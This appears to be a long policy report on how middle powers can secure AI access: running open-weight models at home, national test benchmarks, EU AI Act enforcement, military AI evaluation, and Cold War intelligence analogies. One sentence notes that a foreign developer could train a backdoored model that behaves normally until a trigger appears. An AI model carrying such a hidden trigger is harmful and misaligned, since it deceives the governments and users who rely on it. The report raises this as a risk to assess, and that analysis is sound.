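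Europe's obvious source of leverage is its control over chipmaking equipment, especially the Dutch company ASML's lithography machines. *Against Comparative Advantage* warns that a country can use such leverage only if it can withstand American retaliation in other areas, such as trade or defence. American companies also have reasons to oppose a cut-off because they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, but Anthropic's customers and revenue didn't stop the June order.

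### Running open-weight models at home

A government that stores an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it whatever the developer or a foreign government decides. Woodward and Rogoyski call this inference sovereignty. They estimate that serving government and critical infrastructure would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

A rough calculation shows why this is affordable. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. A standard cabinet of 32 H100 chips has about 2.6 terabytes of fast memory, so it can hold the model and still have memory left for processing requests. Woodward and Rogoyski give a price of $30,000 to $50,000 per chip for large clusters, which puts a cabinet at between $1 million and $1.6 million. One cabinet can handle only a limited number of requests at once, but $100 million would buy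 60 to 100 cabinets, not counting staff and electricity.

The country still has to import the chips. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), another law firm's briefing, explains that the American chip rule of November 2026 also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think buyers there might pass them on. Losing its chip supply would harm a country slowly, because the chips it already has would keep working, whereas losing access to a model that runs in the supplier's data centre would affect it at once.

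The best open-weight models are Chinese, which creates other risks. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular trigger, and researchers cannot yet reliably detect this. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that the uses where the best AI matters most, such as defence, are also those where trusting China would be most dangerous for Western countries. American open-weight models avoid that problem, but their makers have little reason to publish anything that competes with their paid products.

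The US government may also try to restrict the use of Chinese models. In July 2026, after reports that it was considering this, an association writing for 179 founders and companies asked officials to regulate how people use open models instead of whether developers may publish them. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others then argued publicly that defenders need open models too, while OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for restrictions on the Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to download the weights while they legally can and keep the equipment to run them, because download sites may not stay available.

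Many foreign customers seem to have already decided that the benefits outweigh these risks. CEPA says that European and Asian customers have been looking for less erratic suppliers since the June order. A government can ban businesses from using an open model even if it cannot delete the copies, so CEPA overstates the safety of this option when it says that nobody can suddenly ban one. Woodward and Rogoyski call a weaker model under national control a minimum level of protection. It can sort alarms and review code, but it may not keep up with attackers who have a better model.

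### A test as the price of entry

A much cheaper proposal is for countries to write the tests that developers train their models to pass, instead of trying to build models themselves. Developers launching a model need a number to show that it is better than its rivals, and that number usually comes from a benchmark that outsiders wrote. MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions that students collected for very little money in 2020, featured in model launches for years. If a country writes a respected test in its own language and on its own priorities, developers may spend their own money making their models better at it.

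The proposal has five steps:

1. The country chooses three or four subjects in which national differences matter, such as its language, law, medicine and public safety.
2. It pays experts to write difficult questions, keeps them secret, and asks universities or professional bodies to endorse the test.
3. It publishes the score of every frontier model soon after its release.
4. It replaces questions continually, because developers will master any fixed test within about five to seven years.
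5. It allows firms to sell AI products for certain uses only if the underlying model reaches a minimum score.

The last step is to make a ranking a condition of sale. The suggested budget is $100 million over five years for an institute that would publish three tests within three years. Each test would cost $10 million to $20 million to build and $2 million to $3 million a year to maintain. Three tests with two years of upkeep would cost $42 million to $78 million, which leaves money for staff. AISI spends about $100 million in a little over a year.

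France, for example, could create a medical test for AI. The Haute Autorité de Santé, which advises on which medical products public insurance should cover, would work with university hospitals to write 3,000 questions on diagnosis, French clinical guidelines, French drug names and doctors' legal duties. Clinicians would replace some questions every year, and the authority would raise the pass mark every two years. Software that helps doctors decide on treatment would have to pass before French hospitals could buy it or the public insurer would pay for it. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have a financial reason to make their models better at French medicine.

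EU law would probably limit the French version. A medical device that meets the EU's common standards can be sold in every member state, so France could not simply ban one for failing a French exam. It has more freedom to decide what public insurance pays for and what public hospitals buy. Those decisions would give the state enough influence in France, where it pays for most health care, but much less in a country where patients buy medical software themselves.

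### Whether developers would respond

Some evidence suggests that tests influence how developers train their models. Researchers helped OpenAI build tests in five African languages for GPT-4o, released in 2024. On a set of easy science questions in Hausa, GPT-4o scored 71.4 per cent, compared with 6.1 per cent for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. But GPT-4o was much better at almost everything, so its Hausa score might have risen nearly as much without the test. Isolating the effect of a test would require comparing languages that got one with similar languages that did not.

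Developers can also raise a score without making the product much better. A company could pay French doctors to write thousands of similar questions and train its model on them. The model might then answer exam questions well but still miss something important in a confusing patient record. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a leading programming test, partly because models had seen some of its problems during training.

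Keeping the questions secret helps, but it's hard to do. To test a closed model, the French authority has to send its questions to the developer's servers, so it needs a contract that forbids the company to store them. It must also limit the number of attempts. Suppose the pass mark is 80 per cent and a model would score 79 per cent on an unlimited number of questions. On 3,000 questions, it has about a 9 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the developer submits 20 slightly different versions, each tested on a fresh set of questions, the chance that at least one passes is about 85 per cent.

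Market size matters even more. A developer will prepare for a test if

yearly profit from the market × years before the test changes > cost of preparing

The cost of preparing does not fall much when there are fewer buyers. The figures in this table are invented and assume that the test stays the same for three years.

| Market | Profit over three years | Cost of preparing | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
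| One large country | $120 million | $30 million | Prepare for the test |
| One small country | $6 million | $30 million | Leave the market |
| Twelve small countries with one shared test | $72 million | $30 million | Prepare for the test |

A small country that sets its own test may lose access to good products. Sharing a test with other countries would help, but countries with different languages, laws and treatment guidelines would lose part of the reason for having their own.

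Even in the large market, the developer spends $30 million on extra training and documents, a small part of the cost of a frontier model. A developer needs to spend only enough to pass the national tests, while supporters of the proposal expect those tests to redirect training budgets worth billions. A local company could also adapt an open-weight model to the test, perhaps for a few million dollars. Hospitals would still get better products, though the country would have little influence on frontier models.

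### The EU's powers and Leicht's objection

The EU already has more legal power over frontier developers than any other government outside the United States and China. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". They must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 is above that line and DeepSeek's V3 is below it.

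The European Commission can demand documents as well as access to a model, and it can order the developer to reduce a risk. If that fails, it can restrict the model or remove it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

These powers would not support a test of French medicine, because they concern dangers such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. The Act's separate rules on high-risk uses cover much medical AI, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission only recently gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so it is too early to judge how firmly it will enforce them.

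In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, written before the June order, Leicht predicts that the EU will not enforce its AI rules once they become a real burden, because developers would ask the American government to step in and Europe has a lot to lose from retaliation. He accepts that the EU's privacy law changed how companies behave worldwide, but thinks the law had this effect because few politicians were paying attention. Now that governments consider AI strategically vital, he sees no prospect of Washington letting other countries decide how American companies build it. European worries about Pax Silica and regulatory freedom fit that prediction.

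Leicht also anticipates the reply that a national test only sets conditions for selling in one country. He writes that if a developer has to change its training to enter a large market, the condition regulates development in practice. A test is therefore more likely to provoke Washington the more it changes frontier training, and one that avoids a dispute may change very little.

A medical exam is a better candidate than most. American officials would find it difficult to object to French hospitals checking a product before buying it, and few politicians would notice such a technical matter. Leicht thinks outside regulation works best under these conditions. He wants middle powers to concentrate on using AI well and protecting themselves against misuse, and a test that helps hospitals reject bad software serves that aim even if no American developer changes anything.

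### What each choice protects against

The options protect against different problems, so a cheap one cannot simply replace an expensive one.

| Problem | Own frontier model | Open-weight model run at home | Access agreement | National test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign government cuts off a closed model | Protects | Provides a weaker substitute | Protects if it holds in an emergency | Does not help |
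| A foreign government stops chip exports | Existing chips keep working | Existing chips keep working | Protects only if it covers chips | Does not help |
| Models do poorly in the national language or law | Protects if trained for it | Users can adapt the model | Does not help | Reveals the problem and may lead to a fix |
| A product is unsafe or its seller exaggerates | Needs separate testing | Needs separate testing | Does not help | Protects if the test is good |
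| Approximate cost | $500 billion over four years | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Mostly political concessions | $100 million over five years |

Suppose a French hospital had bought a diagnostic tool that ran on Fable 5 and had passed the national exam. The tool would have stopped working on 12 June despite its certificate. The exam could have prolonged the interruption, because any replacement model would have needed to pass it too. A country that makes an exam compulsory should therefore test at least one open-weight model in advance and keep a copy running on its own computers. The combined cost would still be well below 1 per cent of Leicht's estimate for a frontier project.

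## From capable models to use in the economy and the armed forces

Access to a good model does little for a country's hospitals, factories or army until people there rely on the model for tasks they used to do another way. CNAS's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) argues that the largest long-term benefits will go to countries that put inventions into widespread use, even if a rival has the better model. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding draws a similar conclusion from earlier technologies.

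### What has to happen before anyone relies on a model

In *From Data to Victory* (2026), Emily Goldman, a strategist at the NSA, and Robert Grossman, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, compare putting a model into service to climbing a ladder. They write that an organisation has to complete a software project, then a data project and then a machine-learning project, and can fail at any of them. Goldman and Grossman list six common causes of failure: poor data, inadequate computing systems, an inaccurate model, a model that never leaves the laboratory, poor integration with existing systems, and staff who cannot work effectively with the model.

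Only one of the six risks concerns the quality of the model. If each risk had a 20 per cent chance of stopping a project, independently of the others, 26 per cent of projects would succeed. A perfect model would raise that to 33 per cent, while halving all six risks would raise it to 53 per cent.

The US Defense Department is an example of how long these steps can take. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the department often cannot train models on data from its own operations because its contracts leave the rights with the seller. The department also has too few officials who can write contracts that charge for actual use instead of a fixed price. A new engineer waits most of a year for a security clearance. Permission to run a system on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the developer has probably released a better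 model.

Staff also need training, because language models give wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Unless staff know how a system performs on their own task, they may avoid using it, or trust it too much and pass on its mistakes. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department relies mainly on benchmarks supplied by the companies selling the models.

Private firms have similar trouble putting capable models to use. Stanford HAI reports productivity gains of 14 to 15 per cent in customer support and 26 per cent in software development, where managers can easily check the output. Gains are smaller in tasks that need deeper reasoning, and the evidence for whole economies is early and mixed. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology finding that 95 per cent of American AI deployments had no measurable effect on profit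 or loss, though some may have saved time that nobody measured.

### Who uses AI, and what the figures count

Stanford's AI Index for 2026 reports that 53 per cent of people had adopted generative AI, which produces text, images or code, within three years of its mass-market launch. But it puts use in the United States at 28.3 per cent, 24th in the world.

The 53 per cent comes from a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. The 28.3 per cent is Microsoft's estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) explains that Microsoft starts from activity on more than a billion Windows devices and adjusts for people who use other devices. The AI Index, however, calls Microsoft's figures "survey-based".

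By early 2026 the United States had risen three places to 21st, at 31.3 per cent, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The rise means very little, because the countries it overtook, Denmark, Germany and Poland, had been at most 0.4 points ahead. The United States is still far behind the leaders, the United Arab Emirates at 70.1 per cent and Singapore at 63.4.

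Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that its coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and that it uses a regional average for some countries without enough data. The bigger limitation is that it counts someone who asks a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who uses AI all day.

| Indicator | What it counts | Result | What it leaves out |
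|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, early 2026 | People aged 15–64 who used a generative AI product | United States 31.3%, UAE 70.1% | How often they use it and for what |
| American survey in the AI Index | People aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 53% | Other countries |
| Survey of organisations in the AI Index, 2025 | Organisations that use AI | 88% | How much of their work depends on it |
| AI agents in the AI Index, 2025 | Use of agents in each business function | Single digits in nearly all functions | Whether the agents do the job well |
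| Industrial robots in the AI Index, 2024 | New robots installed | China 54% of the world total | Whether the robots use AI |

Estimates of how many firms use AI also depend on the definition of use. Klaassen and McDonald write that only 40 per cent of American and European firms have integrated AI into their workflows, less than half the AI Index's figure. A company where one department tries a chatbot can count as a user in one survey and not in another.

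Measures of output can also mislead. Microsoft reports that programmers uploaded code to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software, 78 per cent more often in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that doesn't show that they produced 78 per cent more useful software.

Better models seem to increase use. In South Korea, the share of people using generative AI rose from 25.9 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 37.1 per cent in early 2026. Microsoft links part of the rise to GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. Japan's share also grew quickly as models improved in Japanese, although new government policies took effect in the same period. A country that puts adoption first therefore still benefits when models improve, particularly in its own language.

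### China's targets and the question of trust

China's government has made AI adoption a goal in its own right. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, set out an "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The plan aims for the penetration rate of intelligent devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

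These targets are not comparable with Microsoft's estimate that 15.4 per cent of working-age people in China used generative AI in the first half of 2025, because the targets are for the spread of devices and software. Depending on how officials calculate the rate, a phone with a built-in assistant could help meet the target even if its owner never opened the assistant.

Klaassen and McDonald think China may be years ahead in deployment. They cite 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction, and 260 hospitals that use DeepSeek's models. These figures show that Chinese institutions install AI quickly, but not how much it improves their work. Klaassen and McDonald also report that virtual doctors developed at Tsinghua University diagnose patients with 93 per cent accuracy, but they don't say how accurate human doctors would be on the same cases.

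They attribute part of China's speed to trust. In a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. Yet Microsoft's figures for the first half of 2025 show that 26.3 per cent of Americans used generative AI, compared with 15.4 per cent of people in China. Thin data on China may explain some of the difference, but trust isn't enough by itself. Stanford HAI finds that use rises strongly with income per person, and people also need a good internet connection to use a chatbot.

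The attitudes found in the same survey might still help explain why the United States trails other rich countries. In a separate survey, Stanford HAI found that only 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54 per cent.

### Why the Pentagon may need better tests

The case for putting evaluation first is most concrete in the armed forces, where mistakes can kill people and no commercial benchmark covers the work. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts 8,208 benchmarking studies of language models in 2025, up from 54 in 2022. Only about 2 per cent concerned defence, and most of those tested knowledge of cyberattacks or biological weapons.

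CSIS recommends uplift studies, in which people do the same task with and without AI. Researchers studying a planning staff might compare how long decisions take, how many errors they contain and whether the plans comply with the law of war. The tests should include missing information and an enemy trying to deceive the staff. CSIS has an interest in the proposal because it wants to build such tests itself. It gives no results from uplift studies of military work.

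Another CSIS article, *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy*, reports that small language models behave differently from large ones when asked about foreign policy decisions. An army that tests a large model in a data centre therefore cannot assume that a smaller one on a vehicle's computer will give the same advice.

Even so, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry report that the US military used Claude, through the Maven targeting system, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. In the latest public test results, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven may have improved a great deal since then, but outsiders cannot tell.

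Human review offers less protection as the pace rises. Intelligence officials want Maven to support 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. The army would need 83 analysts working without a break to spend five minutes checking each decision, but only six to spend 20 seconds. According to an investigation by +972 Magazine, Israeli reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a suspected militant by a system called Lavender, though the Israeli military disputes parts of that account.

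Kane and Chaudhry also cite the American Patriot air defence batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three crew members. The batteries worked largely automatically, and their operators had learned to trust them. Patriot had been tested for decades, so the example is less favourable to testing than it first appears. It suggests that testers should study how people use a machine as well as whether it works.

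### The Pentagon's shrinking test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the office that independently checks American weapons, has lost much of its staff. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office in May 2025 to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and gave it seven days to end all contractor support. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

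Later reports describe a deeper cut because they start from authorised civilian posts, which Hegseth reduced from 126 to 30. By September 2025 the office was back up to 45 positions, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which summarises a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Part of that increase may come from counting military staff, since the original order allowed for 15 of them alongside the 30 civilians.

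The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, so the fall overstates the loss of oversight. But in February 2026 the office covered only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps. Remaining staff told the auditors that they were handling weapons outside their expertise. The GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case of this.

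In August 2026 the office's annual reports became unavailable to the public. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said that adversaries could use AI tools to turn the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. Two Democratic members of Congress demanded an explanation, because the law requires the office to publish the reports. Congress can still read them, but outside experts can no longer easily check whether the Pentagon has fixed the faults.

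The cuts are stronger evidence that weapons testing has weakened overall than that AI testing has. Kane and Chaudhry note that DOT&E had not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. A separate office for responsible AI began writing clearer testing procedures in spring 2026 and then lost staff as well. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to assign responsibility for AI, but by August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three.

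Hegseth defends faster fielding by arguing that delay is also dangerous. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was willing to buy more equipment that disappointed if troops got useful equipment sooner.

### What Ukraine teaches about learning in use

The best argument for speed comes from Ukraine, where both armies change their drones faster than a conventional test programme could follow. In one exchange described by Goldman and Grossman, Russian forces jammed the radio signals that Ukrainian operators used to steer drones. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began to use drones with a vision model on board. The operator marked a target, such as a tank, in the camera image before the drone reached the jammed area. The model then checked later images often enough to keep track of the target, scoring every patch for how likely it was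 to show the target, and the drone steered towards the best match. In 2025 Russia regained an advantage with drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which an enemy cannot jam.

Goldman and Grossman use such cases to argue for what they call analytic superiority, an advantage in collecting data, building models and deploying them in military systems while preventing an adversary from doing the same. They think a good enough model in service is always worth more than a better one in the laboratory. They value evaluation as one requirement alongside data, infrastructure and a strategy for choosing problems, whereas CSIS thinks evaluation is what is missing.

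In *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026), published by the US Army War College, the defence analyst Branko Ruzic goes further in praising speed, comparing Western programmes that take five to ten years with rivals that adapt in 6 to 18 months. Russia's Lancet attack drone costs $30,000 to $35,000 and often destroys equipment worth millions. Its maker changes the design within weeks of hearing from operators. Ukraine's government-backed Brave1 programme moves commercial technology into combat within weeks, and Ukrainian software developers work close to the units they supply.

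Ruzic's evidence doesn't show that skipping tests made these weapons better. The Lancet's 77.7 per cent hit rate is Russia's own claim, and he acknowledges that secrecy limits public knowledge of how often the drones fail. Russia and Ukraine also differ from Western countries in money, urgency and willingness to accept casualties, so skipping tests is only one possible reason for their speed. Ruzic thinks a peacetime army cannot reproduce Ukraine's system, which depends on a threat to the country's existence, but that other armies could copy parts of it, such as placing engineers with combat units.

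Ruzic also wants the Pentagon to judge weapons by their cost for each target destroyed. In his example, a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, and a $30,000 attack drone that destroys one costs $30,000. But the second figure assumes that every drone hits. At the hit rate claimed for the Lancet, the cost would be about $38,600 per target, and at a hit rate of 30 per cent it would be $100,000. The calculation also leaves out the Reaper's missiles and the reconnaissance drone that finds the Lancet's target. The measure works only if someone counts hits and misses honestly, so his proposal also requires evaluation on the battlefield.

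People learn most from using a system when its mistakes have minor consequences and are quickly visible. A drone's camera usually shows whether the drone reached the tank, so every flight tests its steering. If a targeting system mistakes a school for a barracks, the explosion looks the same as a correct strike, and the army may not discover the mistake for weeks, if ever. Combat experience can therefore improve a drone's steering much faster than its choice of targets.

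### Does testing lead to more use or better results?

Supporters of testing argue that it speeds up adoption. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025), Schmidt and Guertin, two former directors of the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), argue that commanders hesitate to rely on equipment whose limits they don't know, so cutting tests can slow its spread. Kane and Chaudhry make the same argument about AI, and Klaassen and McDonald extend it to the public, whose trust they hope to win through independent evaluation. The argument is plausible, but none of the three articles gives data showing that better testing led to more use.

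It is easier to argue, at least in principle, that testing can improve results. In the invented example below, a tool identifies vehicles correctly 60 per cent of the time overall and analysts 84 per cent, matching the 2024 Maven figures. Half the images show clear weather and half show snow.

| How the unit works | Correct in clear weather | Correct in snow | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the tool | 95% | 25% | 60% |
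| Never use the tool | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Use the tool only in clear weather | 95% | 84% | 89.5% |

A commander who knew only the overall scores would reject the tool, but one who had the results for each kind of weather would use it for half the images, get better results than the analysts alone and free half their time. This gain depends on testing the tool separately in each of the conditions the unit will meet, which a vendor's general benchmark is unlikely to do.

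Testing need not take years. Much of the delay that Kane and Chaudhry describe comes from security approval, which checks whether a system endangers the network it runs on. They propose speeding up this approval and keeping a separate check of whether the system does its job. AISI's evaluation of Mythos took about a week, so some capability tests fit within the Pentagon's 30 days. Trials with soldiers under realistic pressure would take longer. Schmidt and Guertin suggest that units try small updates alongside proven systems and be able to reverse them.

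An army could test the claim about adoption by giving the same tool to two groups of similar units, telling only one group where the tool works and where it fails, and comparing how often each group used it and how many errors reached a commander. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did part of such a study in 2024, when it evaluated Maven against human analysts.

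## What the historical comparisons show

Armies rarely run experiments of that kind, so people who argue about AI policy often compare AI with the atomic bomb, missiles, steam-age machinery, copied computers and satellite navigation. Each comparison helps only if what was scarce in the earlier case is also scarce in AI.

### Scientists and factories in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, a secret US government programme, built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. People who want a crash programme for AI often cite it, and Chris Wright, the US Energy Secretary, has explicitly compared the two. Burnham and Fixler (2025), in *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons*, think this misreads the history. They credit the bomb to decades of support for basic science, open exchange with allies and the arrival of physicists who had fled fascism, and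 they believe China is now applying those lessons. They are right about the refugees, but most federal funding of basic research came after the war.

The Manhattan Project's spending suggests that its bottleneck was producing the bomb material rather than designing the bombs. *Atomic Audit* (Schwartz et al., 1998) puts the project's cost up to August 1945 at about $1.9 billion. More than four-fifths went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made enriched uranium and plutonium, and about 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. Factories cost more than laboratories, so the budget alone doesn't prove that the factories were the scarcer input. The timing is better evidence, because the designers trusted their uranium bomb enough to use it without a full test but had to wait for the uranium.

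Germany had eminent physicists but never built the plants needed to make an atomic bomb. In June 1942 its leaders decided against a crash programme, because a bomb would take three or four years and the army needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Scientists and factories seem to have been complements, as researchers and chips may be in AI.

The Manhattan Project is a poor comparison for AI funding, because in 1942 only the government would pay for plants on the scale the project needed. It took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. The same share today would be roughly $120 billion a year, about a sixth of what Goldman Sachs expects the largest American technology companies to spend on infrastructure in 2026.

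### German specialists after 1945

People who put talent first often cite the scientists the victors took from Germany after the Second World War. Rehman (2025) argues in *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* that managing AI talent will matter far more than tracking chips and models. In Operation Paperclip, the United States brought over more than 1,600 German specialists, who played a leading part in its rocket programme. The Soviet Union took about 3,000 people in a single operation and put hundreds to work on its nuclear programme.

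The United States and the Soviet Union both took German missile specialists, so these recruits cannot easily explain why either country got ahead. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history by Bird and Bird, counts 400 missile scientists and technicians among the Germans who went to the Soviet Union and describes their early help as significant. Most had gone home by the mid-1950s, before the Soviet Union first flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957. They helped the programme start quickly, but Soviet engineers and factories did the later work.

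The German engineers were valuable because they had built the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, and nobody else had that experience. Engineers at frontier AI developers also have unpublished know-how. But rivals often reproduce a new AI method within months, and no government can forcibly relocate AI researchers as the Soviet army did the German engineers.

Rehman's story of Qian Xuesen shows more clearly how much one person's move can matter. Qian, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California, worked for the American government during the Second World War. Officials later falsely accused him of espionage and expelled him in 1955, and he went on to found China's missile and space programmes. China also received Soviet missiles and advisers in those years, so it is hard to say how much time Qian saved.

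Rehman wants Congress to give green cards to foreign students who earn doctorates in science and engineering. He also favours banning American citizens from working for Chinese AI companies. He would put Chinese-born AI scientists through a "draconian" clearance process, though Qian's case is a warning against that kind of suspicion.

### How Americans came to believe in a missile gap

In the late 1950s the American government lacked knowledge about the Soviet Union. On 7 November 1957, a month after the Soviets launched Sputnik, a panel gave the National Security Council a report on the danger of a Soviet attack. According to a State Department editorial note, the study was one of several the council had ordered on civil defence and shelters, and more than ninety people contributed to it.

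*Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), known as the Gaither Report after the chairman of the panel that wrote it, warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to attack with intercontinental missiles, against which American bombers would be "almost completely vulnerable". The belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead became known as the missile gap.

American agencies had very little direct evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union had. In February 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his country was mass-producing them, and CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact. The armed services also knew that their estimates could affect their budgets, and the Air Force gave the highest figures.

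| Source of the estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | About 200 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | About 50 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Daniel Ellsberg's later account | 4 |

Many writers repeat the figure of four Soviet long-range missiles, which comes from the memoir of Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) estimates 10 to 25 launchers, a range that allows for undiscovered sites. Both figures were far below what the Air Force had expected, and the United States already had more missiles in service.

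### What the satellites could and could not settle

American U-2 spy planes had photographed the Soviet test sites but not most of the places where missiles might be in service. President Eisenhower also stopped the flights for 16 months, partly because of Soviet complaints. In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona satellite returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported in spring 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. By that summer, satellite pictures had shown that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites.

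The analysts could rule out a large hidden missile force long before the satellites had covered the whole country, although showing that something does not exist usually means looking almost everywhere. By September 1961 they believed they had good coverage of more than half of the likely areas. If the satellites had seen a random half, they would have missed any one hidden complex half the time, but all of ten hidden complexes only about once in a thousand times. The analysts could not rule out a few extra sites this way.

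Later evidence supports the September estimate, which projected that the Soviet Union would have 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and expected about 250. A later estimate published by the State Department put the number in operation on 1 October 1963 at 105 to 120. The satellites also confirmed an alarming estimate that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe.

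Bird and Bird think the corrected estimate gave Washington a better basis for buying weapons and exposed Khrushchev's bluff during the Berlin crisis. Yet the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the 1960s, so better information about its rival did not end the build-up.

In July 2022, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists used the example of the missile gap to warn against claims of an "AI gap" with China. It recommended better intelligence and cited the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can easily fake advances in AI. Part of that warning has held up poorly. The Soviet Union had chosen not to build many of its first missiles, whereas Chinese developers have since released models that testers judged to be only months behind the best American ones.

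Testing a published model is easier than counting missiles in a closed country, and British and American testers assessed Kimi K3 within a week of its launch. But outsiders cannot examine unreleased models. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec says the true gap could be larger or smaller than public comparisons suggest. Satellite photographs of a data centre give some indication of its compute but almost none of how capable its models are.

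### The Soviet bomb that came early

A decade before the missile gap, American intelligence made the opposite mistake and underestimated Soviet progress. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the CIA's forecasts. In October 1946 its analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 was the most likely date and mid-1950 the earliest. They repeated that forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

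The analysts had reasoned from the scarcity of one input, uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly on ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent. Washington and London had bought up foreign supplies, and Western governments restricted exports of related equipment. The analysts assumed that these measures were working and concluded that the Soviet programme was severely short of material.

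The analysts also had evidence to the contrary. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. Such pure calcium had no plausible use except making uranium metal, and the quantity was enough to make as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys instead, although the Soviet Union was already mining usable ore in the Urals.

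An estimate from June 1947 gave an "absolute lower limit" for when the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb. It assumed that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb 31 months after that, so the same pace would produce a Soviet bomb in January 1950. But Soviet scientists had help from espionage, published American information and German specialists, and they already knew that a bomb would work.

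An American weather plane picked up traces of the test on 3 September, according to the National Security Archive. Direct measurement succeeded after reasoning from inputs had failed. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts that Washington was surprised again in August 1953, when the first Soviet thermonuclear test came only nine months after the American one.

Anyone who estimates China's AI capability from its legal chip supply could make the same mistake, because smugglers have supplied much of its compute. But the Soviet Union needed only a few kilograms of plutonium for its 1949 test, so the case fits Heim's point about single important projects and is a much weaker guide to running millions of AI agents.

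The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites the four-year American nuclear monopoly as a reason to doubt that any lead in AI will last. That monopoly lasted much longer than the present gap between American and Chinese models, but it did not give the United States lasting control over Soviet behaviour.

### Jeffrey Ding's argument about spreading technology

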